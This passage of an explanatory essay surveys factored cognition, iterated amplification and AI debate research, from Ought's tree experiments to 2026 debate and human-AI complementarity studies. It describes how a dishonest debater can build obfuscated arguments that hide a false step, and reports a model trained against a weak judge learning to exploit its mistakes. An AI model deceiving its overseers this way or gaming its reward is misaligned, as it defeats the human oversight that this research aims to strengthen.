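
To save time, Ought introduced oracles, participants who knew the full background and had no limits. They directly answered subquestions that a tree could clearly handle, so that everyone else could focus on the doubtful ones. This makes larger questions practical to study, but it relies on the assumption that the branches the oracles replaced would have worked. If that is wrong, the experiment can succeed even though the full tree would have failed.

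In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, where people build an answer from pieces, to factored evaluation, where they judge answers that experts have already written. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, someone might decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

The main practical reason was that any interestingly complex task required "extremely large trees of work". Oracles were one way around this, and they suggested a second step, in which an opponent could choose which branch to examine and would win by finding one where the decomposition failed. An experiment with experts who answer and opponents who look for faults is already close to factored evaluation.

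Ought had three other reasons. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, it makes little sense to reconstruct them from small steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Finally, a model can't copy people perfectly, so its training has to show which departures from their answers are harmless and which are serious. Judgements of which answer is better provide this information, which demonstrations alone don't.

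Trees soon became too large in evaluation as well, so changing the task didn't solve the problem of size. Ought still did some work on producing answers from pieces. It trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to split factual questions, search Google for the parts and combine the results. The system correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a public collection. For numerical estimates, people demonstrated how to split questions, such as finding the number of cells in a frog by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of one cell. The model reproduced the human steps in only 15% of new cases. Ought called these results weak evidence that training language models to split questions might be promising.

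### What failures of small experiments mean

Critics have since cited the relay as evidence that people can't divide hard problems well. Others think such a small test with untrained people is at most weak evidence against factored cognition. Part of the disagreement is about skill. Most of the relay's volunteers played only a few times, and they developed useful habits as they went along, so a team that practised for months might do much better.

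Research on intelligence tests supports the view that splitting a problem is a separate skill. MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *a core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021) summarises a 2017 experiment in which John Duncan and colleagues gave people standard test problems already split into parts. The problems became "trivially easy". This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the parts, and that people may not need much ability to answer well-chosen subquestions. The result is less reassuring for HCH, where somebody in the tree has to find the split. If intelligence tests largely measure the ability to split problems, people may differ in it a great deal and may not be able to learn it just by practising on a web app.

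The other part of the disagreement is about scale. Before anyone had played the relay, one researcher who was hopeful about IDA predicted that a hard Project Euler problem would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take one person. That would mean over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. They thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, but were unsure how much slower the relay would be. If someone already expected the relay to fail on most hard problems, those failures give them little reason to change their mind about IDA.

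In this view, IDA's strength comes from trees too large for any experiment with people. If each person asks two subquestions and the tree extends 99 levels below the top, it contains 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10³⁰, people. With perfect distillation, 99 rounds of IDA could approximate this tree. A tree that large could use methods that would be hopeless for ten people, such as trying every possible way to split a question and comparing the results.

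But this makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Another researcher pointed out that IDA could then work even if nobody ever showed that people who hadn't read a textbook could solve the book's hardest exercise in short turns. The defender of IDA agreed, and added that Ought had probably not expected to manage this without automation. Ought seems to have chosen hard tests because success would have been strong evidence for its approach, but failure is much weaker evidence against it, since the tests may have been too hard for a group of that size.

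Small experiments can still test IDA's key assumption, that a person with helpers does better than the same person alone. For the relay, this means comparing a chain of players with one player who has only ten minutes. By that standard, the four solved problems may be small successes, since the researchers expected each to take one person at least 20 minutes. The solutions may also have been due to luck, if a player was skilled enough to solve the whole problem in a single turn. The results don't show which is true, because nobody recorded what each player could do alone.

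A better test would use the same practised people for both conditions and gradually make the problems harder. If the helpers' advantage shrank to nothing as the problems became harder, that would count against the hypothesis, even with small groups. IDA can't reach a tree of 10³⁰ people unless each additional level still improves the answers.

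## Checking an expert's answer one step at a time

In factored evaluation, people judge an answer that somebody else has produced, and each person sees one piece. Ought switched to it in 2019, partly because trees that build answers had become too large. The people in the tree only have to tell a good answer from a bad one, with help from experts they can't fully trust, rather than solve a hard question themselves.

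### Why judging can be easier than producing

Checking that 43 × 47 = 2,021 takes one multiplication, whereas someone who looked for those factors by trying each prime in turn would rule out thirteen primes before reaching 43.

Similarly, an argument can be much easier to refute than to confirm. If it needs all of its steps, a judge who sees one bad step can reject it without understanding the rest. To confirm that a long argument has no bad step, the judge may have to check everything. Factored evaluation therefore usually relies on a second expert who knows the material and has a reason to point out faults, and it works only as well as that expert can find them.

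### The 2019 game

Ought tested this with album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from, so the judge had some reliable facts.

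Suppose one expert says the reviewer found the album dull, and the other says the reviewer recommended it. The judge might ask what the last paragraph says about the songs. The experts again give different answers, and a new judge decides which is honest. The new judge can also ask up to six questions, and each of those goes to another judge. A branch ends when a judge chooses an answer without asking anything.

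Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Players invented some tactics, but many only suited this game's rules or music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would have to concentrate on developing strategies instead of working on them occasionally, and that a background in probability and logic would help. In one promising strategy, the judge asks the experts which procedure to use for choosing between them, and then follows it. In another, each expert first writes out a complete argument in a standard format. Ought didn't think any of the strategies was enough alone. Skilled players also sometimes misread questions, so Ought began to plan for several people to do each subtask and vote.

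One tree ran for more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the main question, although 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments and the tree had grown to 42 subquestions. If every judge asks six questions, a tree reaches 42 subquestions after only two levels (6 + 36). Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts explored a single branch and conceded the rest. Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for reading comprehension.

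### Rating the steps of a written argument

In its next experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought had experts write the whole argument in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false, and this verdict served as the correct answer. The expert then supported the claim with quotations from the review, or with subclaims that each had their own quotations. A second expert who had also read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

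Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence. Judges deciding whether the subclaims supported the main claim were told to assume the subclaims were true, because other judges were checking them.

Under a weakest-link rule, the main claim counted as true only if the judges accepted every step. This fits Ought's priority of not accepting false claims, but it also makes it easy to reject true ones. If judges accepted each sound step 90% of the time, independently, a true claim with four steps would pass only about 66% of the time.

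At least four people judged each step, so Ought also needed a rule for combining their estimates. It picked a percentile and a threshold, and rejected a step if the estimate at that percentile was below the threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so Ought would reject the step with a threshold of 20%. A lower percentile gives more influence to the most sceptical judges.

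The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Ought compared three depths. For each depth, it chose the settings after looking at the data, picking those that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two more trees.

| | Depth 0: claim alone | Depth 1: claim and quotations | Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotations |
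|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The first column shows how much the fitting inflates the results. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. The fitted settings still gave them an accuracy of 0.55, while rejecting every claim without reading it would have given 0.51. Accuracy was higher when judges saw evidence, but the difference between depths 1 and 2 is about two trees, and Ought said that its results don't show whether the two depths differ. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400. Factored cognition would need further splitting to make an argument easier to judge, and the experiment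 therefore provides little evidence that it does.

The best settings at depth 2 practically gave every judge a veto. Each tree received about 32 judgements, and a claim passed only if hardly any of them was below 23%. Ought reported how three other settings would have changed the result at this depth. The counts in this table follow from its published rates:

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true | Accuracy |
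|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Someone choosing settings in advance might well have picked the middle row, which accepts a step if about three-quarters of its judges find it more likely than not. With these settings, about a third of the false claims passed, though Ought's discussion lists nine that did, one more than its rates imply. With the settings in the last row, judges who had evidence did no better than the fitted result for judges who had none. The settings matter so much because judges often disagreed about the same step, and most leaned towards believing claims, including false ones.

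One of the false claims that passed in the middle row was, in simplified form, that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
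4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judges of the top step had to assume all of this and decide whether the main claim followed. None of the four subclaims connects the excitement with the politics, although the main claim seems to follow from them. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges hadn't read the review, so they had to notice the missing link themselves. The second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was none to that effect.

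Missing evidence of this kind contributed to eight of the nine errors. In other cases the evidence existed but didn't fit in the rebuttal, which could be only 200 characters long. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The review made it clear that they were immature adults, one a college graduate, but these clues were spread over the text. True claims failed for similar reasons. A reviewer can show over a whole paragraph that a film is good without stating it in any single sentence.

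Ought's own staff also wrote both the claims and the arguments, with instructions to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Ought proposed that in future experts should be able to rebut a step with a claim of their own, which the other side could then rebut. That would make the method much more like a debate.

### Debate follows one path down the tree

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI through debate. Two copies of a model defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides who won. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honest answers are easier to defend.

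Beth Barnes, who studied debate with Christiano at OpenAI, compared it with HCH in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. If someone in HCH wants to know where to go on holiday, separate copies of that person look up flight prices, climates and travel restrictions, and the person combines their reports. In a debate, two models each propose a destination. The first objects that the user's passport won't be ready in time for the second's choice. The second replies that a faster passport service costs less than the more expensive flight to the first's choice. They discuss passports because they disagree about them, and the judge doesn't have to look into climates.

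Debaters know the whole argument and want to win it, whereas the copies in HCH have no stake in the final answer and may not know what their subquestion is for. In the earlier tree of 12 million people, with five subquestions each and ten levels below the top, a debate passes through only eleven questions. If just one answer on the bottom level is wrong, an opponent who knows where it is can lead the judge there in ten choices. Someone who picked branches at random would find it about once in 9.8 million attempts.

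Debate is also easier to test with people. Barnes pointed out that a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people who don't know each other's work, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

### Arguments that nobody can fault

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes such tests. People who knew a lot of physics debated physics problems in front of judges who knew little but had passed a test of critical reasoning. Dishonest debaters were evasive at first, or used an ambiguous term and later chose whichever meaning helped them. The researchers countered the second trick with cross-examination. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement had to explain what it meant, so the debater couldn't adapt its meaning to what came later. With an AI debater, a saved copy could take the teammate's place.

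They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the flawed step.

Factoring shows how this is possible. If a number n greater than 2 is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. The calculation proves that 15 has smaller factors without revealing that they are 3 and 5. More refined tests do the same for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a cryptographic challenge, which nobody had factored as of 2020. A dishonest debater can claim that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors and split the argument into two parts, one claiming that there are none below some number X and the other that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is wrong but may not know which, because anyone who could always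 tell could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to succeed, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But it has a general form. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first part is wrong, and if A is true, the second part is wrong. The debater then splits each part again with new uncertain statements, B and C. Exactly one of the resulting four steps is false:

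| What is actually true | The false step |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B implies A |
| A is false and B is false | If B implies A, then A is true |
| A is true and C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| A is true and C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

Each step has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and each has less than a 0.1% chance. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

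A dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step they check is right, while one debater asks them to trust it and the other warns of a hidden flaw. Honest physics arguments were also long. In two that Barnes and Christiano published, less than half of the tree contained around 30 statements, and the largest disagreement over a final statement was between about 100% and 96%.

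As far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well the method works against a better opponent.

IDA has the same problem if a decomposition includes questions the model can't answer. The resulting tree may look just like a good one until someone unpacks all of it. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate or IDA could verify any conclusion that rests on steps people can understand, however many there are. They came to think that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to be wrong only when it contained many flaws. They doubted that the arguments behind many important decisions would meet either condition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats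 obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to match a full examination of the tree.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates each one's probability and how they depend on one another. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the claim that remains at the end. If Alice names the right direction, she gains points in proportion to Bob's error, and otherwise she loses them. Later rounds are worth more points.

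Suppose Alice is dishonest and splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules Bob had to pick it out, and would usually have picked wrongly. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He gives every subclaim a probability of 90% and the main claim a probability of 0%. If Alice objects that one of the estimates is too low and a person judges that subclaim, her expected gain is

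0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

Alice also gains nothing by objecting that Bob's estimate is too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can generally find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average, without using much more computation than she does.

But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He would be completely wrong about the main claim and only 10 percentage points wrong about each subclaim, so Alice would have little to gain by exposing him. The method therefore needs arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim at most a probability ε of being wrong gives the conclusion at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. A majority can be much more stable. The table shows this for a claim that most of 99 published papers support some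 conclusion:

| Papers said to support it | How many of those must be wrong to overturn the majority | Chance that one random check finds a wrong one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

Alice can win by being honest if she can find a stable argument and answer all its subclaims correctly. If her only correct argument is unstable, she loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge couldn't tell her argument from an obfuscated one. A cost forecast based on many comparable transit projects might be stable enough, but a mathematical proof usually isn't, since one wrong step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

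Other conditions limit the result's practical use. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a particular answer can still be wrong. Training has to let Bob adapt to each change in Alice's strategy, which may mean updating him several times for each update of hers. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The theory also assumes that human judgements at the bottom are correct. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it.

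*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the rules. Alice now says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim for the next round. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support her when most do not, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick from them catches her about a quarter of the time. Over d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a ρ of 4, about 64 debates would be enough to expect one success, whereas the full tree with 99 subclaims per split has 970,299 pieces on its lowest level.

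This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do fundamentally better if the only way to use human judgement is to ask it questions. Better rules alone therefore won't make sensitive arguments safe to trust. Barnes and Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2020, that arguments are trustworthy only if random checks could expose their flaws.

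### Tests with language models

The main experiments of 2026 used simpler debates than these, with a few short turns about answers the researchers could verify. Nobody split claims into a tree, so the results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, but they show whether an opponent helps a weaker judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When the same model also learned to criticise the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words because the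 judge favoured long texts, and without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

An opponent doesn't always help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debates with one-sided arguments for five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles. The judges did better with debate in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

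In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of these judges started with a false belief about the topic. They report that reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, to 57.6%. Hearing a single expert argue for one side didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

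## Book summaries and AI-assisted judging

Ought's trees took an hour or more to answer an exam question about a short text. In 2021 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano used a tree to summarise whole novels, with a language model doing most of the summarising and people judging individual steps. Other researchers tried a simpler arrangement, in which a person judges a complete piece of work with advice from a model. Several of these projects also compared how the person and the model did as a pair with how each did alone.

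### Summarising a novel in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books. The books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words. They paid labellers to write and rate summaries. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, so collecting thousands of ratings of whole-book summaries would have been far too expensive. The model couldn't read a whole book either, because it could take in only 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), or about 1,500 words.

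A program therefore cut each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Each step was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten.

| Level | What the model reads | Steps for a typical book |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 |
| Groups of passages | 10 to 13 passage summaries of up to 128 tokens each | About 20 |
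| Larger sections | Up to 8 summaries of up to 192 tokens each | About 3 |
| Whole book | The summaries of the larger sections | 1 |

Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for summarizing passages and for summarizing summaries, but a single model trained on both did better, so they used it for all of these steps. Software also put earlier summaries from the same level in front of each text, as many as would fit, so that the model had some of the story so far.

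Labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries for RLHF. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. Near the top of the tree, this text was other summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary that matched its input but was wrong about the book. Working this way was much faster, though. Comparing two summaries of a passage took about two minutes, and writing one took six or seven.

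Training began with the passages at the start of each book and then added the first summary that combined them. A model trained only on these early tasks did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level, which suggests that the steps are similar enough for training on one part of the tree to carry over to the rest. When training moved to the full tree, the last version of the largest model was worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues never found out why. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. If so, the training signal was weakest near the top of the tree, where people most needed help.

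For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. Some human summaries scored no higher, but human summaries were much better on average. The model's book summaries also scored lower than its summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level carried into the final text.

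### Details that disappear between passages

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is asking for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Someone checking the summary against only that passage could reasonably have accepted it.

Labellers complained most often that the model confused the characters. *In an Instant* is a novel about a girl called Finn, who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one of the model's summaries, her friend Mo dies instead in the first paragraph, then attends a wedding in the last. Each event may have been a plausible reading of the text it came from, but together they make no sense.

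Important information can also be lost because no single passage makes its importance clear. An author may show growing resentment between two characters through dozens of small details. If each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, the resentment never reaches the final summary, even if it is a main theme of the book. Clues in mystery novels can be lost in a similar way because they only matter later. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

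In HCH, a person who notices a contradiction can ask another question about it, but this tree only passed summaries upwards. Wu and colleagues wanted to let labellers consult the book, perhaps through a model that answers questions about it. They decided against this because the models could read only a little text at once and because the change would have complicated the software and the labellers' task.

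The model was also less isolated than the people in Ought's experiments, because it could draw on what it had learned about books in general. The researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed, including the villain Voldemort, and it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". In a summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel, it added characters who appear only in the earlier books. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can work from pieces when it has background knowledge, which is easier than what the factored cognition hypothesis requires of people.

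### How the method relates to IDA

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification, though it leaves out two important parts of IDA.

| Part of IDA | Book summaries |
|---|---|
| Splitting the task | A fixed program cuts the text by length |
| Help from the current model | Its summaries replace reading the book |
| Training signal | People write and compare summaries at single steps |
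| Repetition | Better models supply the summaries for later rounds of training |
| Distillation | The model never learns to summarise a whole book in one step |

The fixed cut removed the need to decide how to divide a problem, which the relay players and Ought's participants had found difficult. It works because every part of a summarising task is another summarising task, whereas a question about transit systems has no such regular structure. Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to choose the split for hard, realistic tasks.

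They didn't attempt distillation because it would have required a model that could read a whole book. Such models now exist. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, enough for several novels. A model that reads the whole text can connect a clue in the first chapter with its explanation in the last, and developers can train it to summarize the book in one step. Some systems still read long texts by calling copies of themselves, but they no longer need a tree just to read a novel.

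Models can now take longer inputs, but the labeller still needs 12 hours to read the book. The tree also let a reader who doubted a sentence in the final summary check it, often by tracing it through the intermediate summaries to the original passage. A summary written in one step has no such trail unless the model adds references to the text. The case for splitting the task now depends on how much people can read and check, since the model's memory is no longer the main limit.

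### Critiques written by a model

A model can also help people judge a finished answer by pointing out its faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of one aspect of a short text. One text was about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and it ended by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The question was where the story takes place. The answer was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that this kingdom was in a video game.

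Some labellers looked for flaws on their own, while others also saw critiques from a model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws, both in the model's answers and in answers written by people. People also wrote deliberately misleading answers, and labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model's critiques.

This experiment counted the flaws found, but judging well also requires a labeller to dismiss criticisms that are wrong. A model may also detect flaws that it doesn't point out, and a person who relies on its critiques would miss them. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could describe what was wrong, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was closing in larger models.

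In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques on a harder task, reviewing programs that ChatGPT had written for users. They trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to comment on faulty lines. To get errors with known descriptions, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working answers and explain each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

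For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed the programs, spending about 50 minutes on each. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors and over 80% of cases with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library a program used.

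However, CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer reviews contained more of them. In a third condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered the model's output, much like Soylent's Verify workers. Contractors did much better with the model than without it. The pairs caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

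### Better than a person, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for cases where a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where they do better than whichever of the two is better alone. IDA needs the team to beat a single copy of the model, which amounts to synergy once the model is better than the person.

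Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the person, the model and the pair. Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference to Hedges' g. With a small correction for the number of participants, this is

g = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation.

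The pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair outscored about 74% of people working alone. But the pairs did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23), so in these experiments it would usually have been better to use only the stronger one.

The average conceals large differences between experiments:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) |
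|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| Model better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

One research team in the meta-analysis used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw a case and a model's prediction, then made the final decision.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Pair |
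|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the model is wrong. People who could barely detect fake reviews would have had little basis for overruling the model.

Some arithmetic shows why a stronger model makes synergy harder. Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases. A person with the final say spoils a share s of its correct answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is

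p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c,

which is higher than p only if (1 − p)c > ps. Suppose the person spoils 5% of the correct answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, the person has to correct more than 7.5% of its mistakes. At 90% they have to correct more than 45%, and at 99% even correcting every mistake wouldn't be enough. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, though. A person who spoils many harmless answers may still be worth having if they catch one dangerous mistake.

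Most experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the results because most experiments hadn't tested the model alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the totals may contain undetected errors.

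These averages are limited evidence about factored cognition, because in most of the decision experiments the person and the model each decided the whole case, and the person then chose what to accept. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and models separate subtasks in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but it came from only four measurements and could easily be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found that division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons. This is encouraging for decomposition but doesn't show that the division caused the improvement, since experiments that divide work may differ from the others in many ways.

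### Sending people the doubtful cases

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to divide the work by choosing which cases people should judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Complementarity means that people and models make different mistakes, so combining their judgements can beat either alone.

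Their fact-checking model split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and rated every claim. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of attempts that agreed as its confidence. The model was right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people hired online and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

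Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%. This left 280 sentences for people to judge. The people's majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these, compared with only 60.5% for the model. Using the human verdicts here gave about 30 more correct answers and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. They picked the cutoff after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

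They then gave raters different parts of the model's work to see which kind of help improved their judgement. The main danger was over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. To measure it, Jain and colleagues took the sentences the model had judged wrongly and compared raters who had help with raters who didn't. Under-reliance is the opposite error of disregarding a model that is right. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences:

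| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Seeing only the evidence helped raters when the model was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the model was right but hurt about as much when it was wrong, and overall these raters did no better than raters without help, even though the screen warned them in several places that the model could be mistaken. A possible reason is that evidence can still be useful when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. A rater who sees only a quotation from a website has to decide what it implies, whereas one who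 sees the verdict can just agree with it. The opposing arguments, a one-round version of debate, neither helped nor hurt, and the raters may have ignored them.

Combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when several raters with evidence judged each doubtful sentence, though part of this improvement may have come from practice. In a later round, individual raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without assistance, up from 75.1%, and combining their unaided judgments with the model's gave 90.3% accuracy. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the model's full output with its confidence made them significantly worse. As people get better at a task, advice from a model that is weaker on those cases helps less and can still mislead them.

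### Mistakes that people stop catching

In 2026 Rishub Jain led two further studies covering a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources, including long stories, science and attempts at deception. They left one source out of the combined test because the model got nearly all of that source's questions right. On the rest, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority verdict 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them was right 69.3% of the time, but the study was too small to distinguish such a gain over the model alone from chance.

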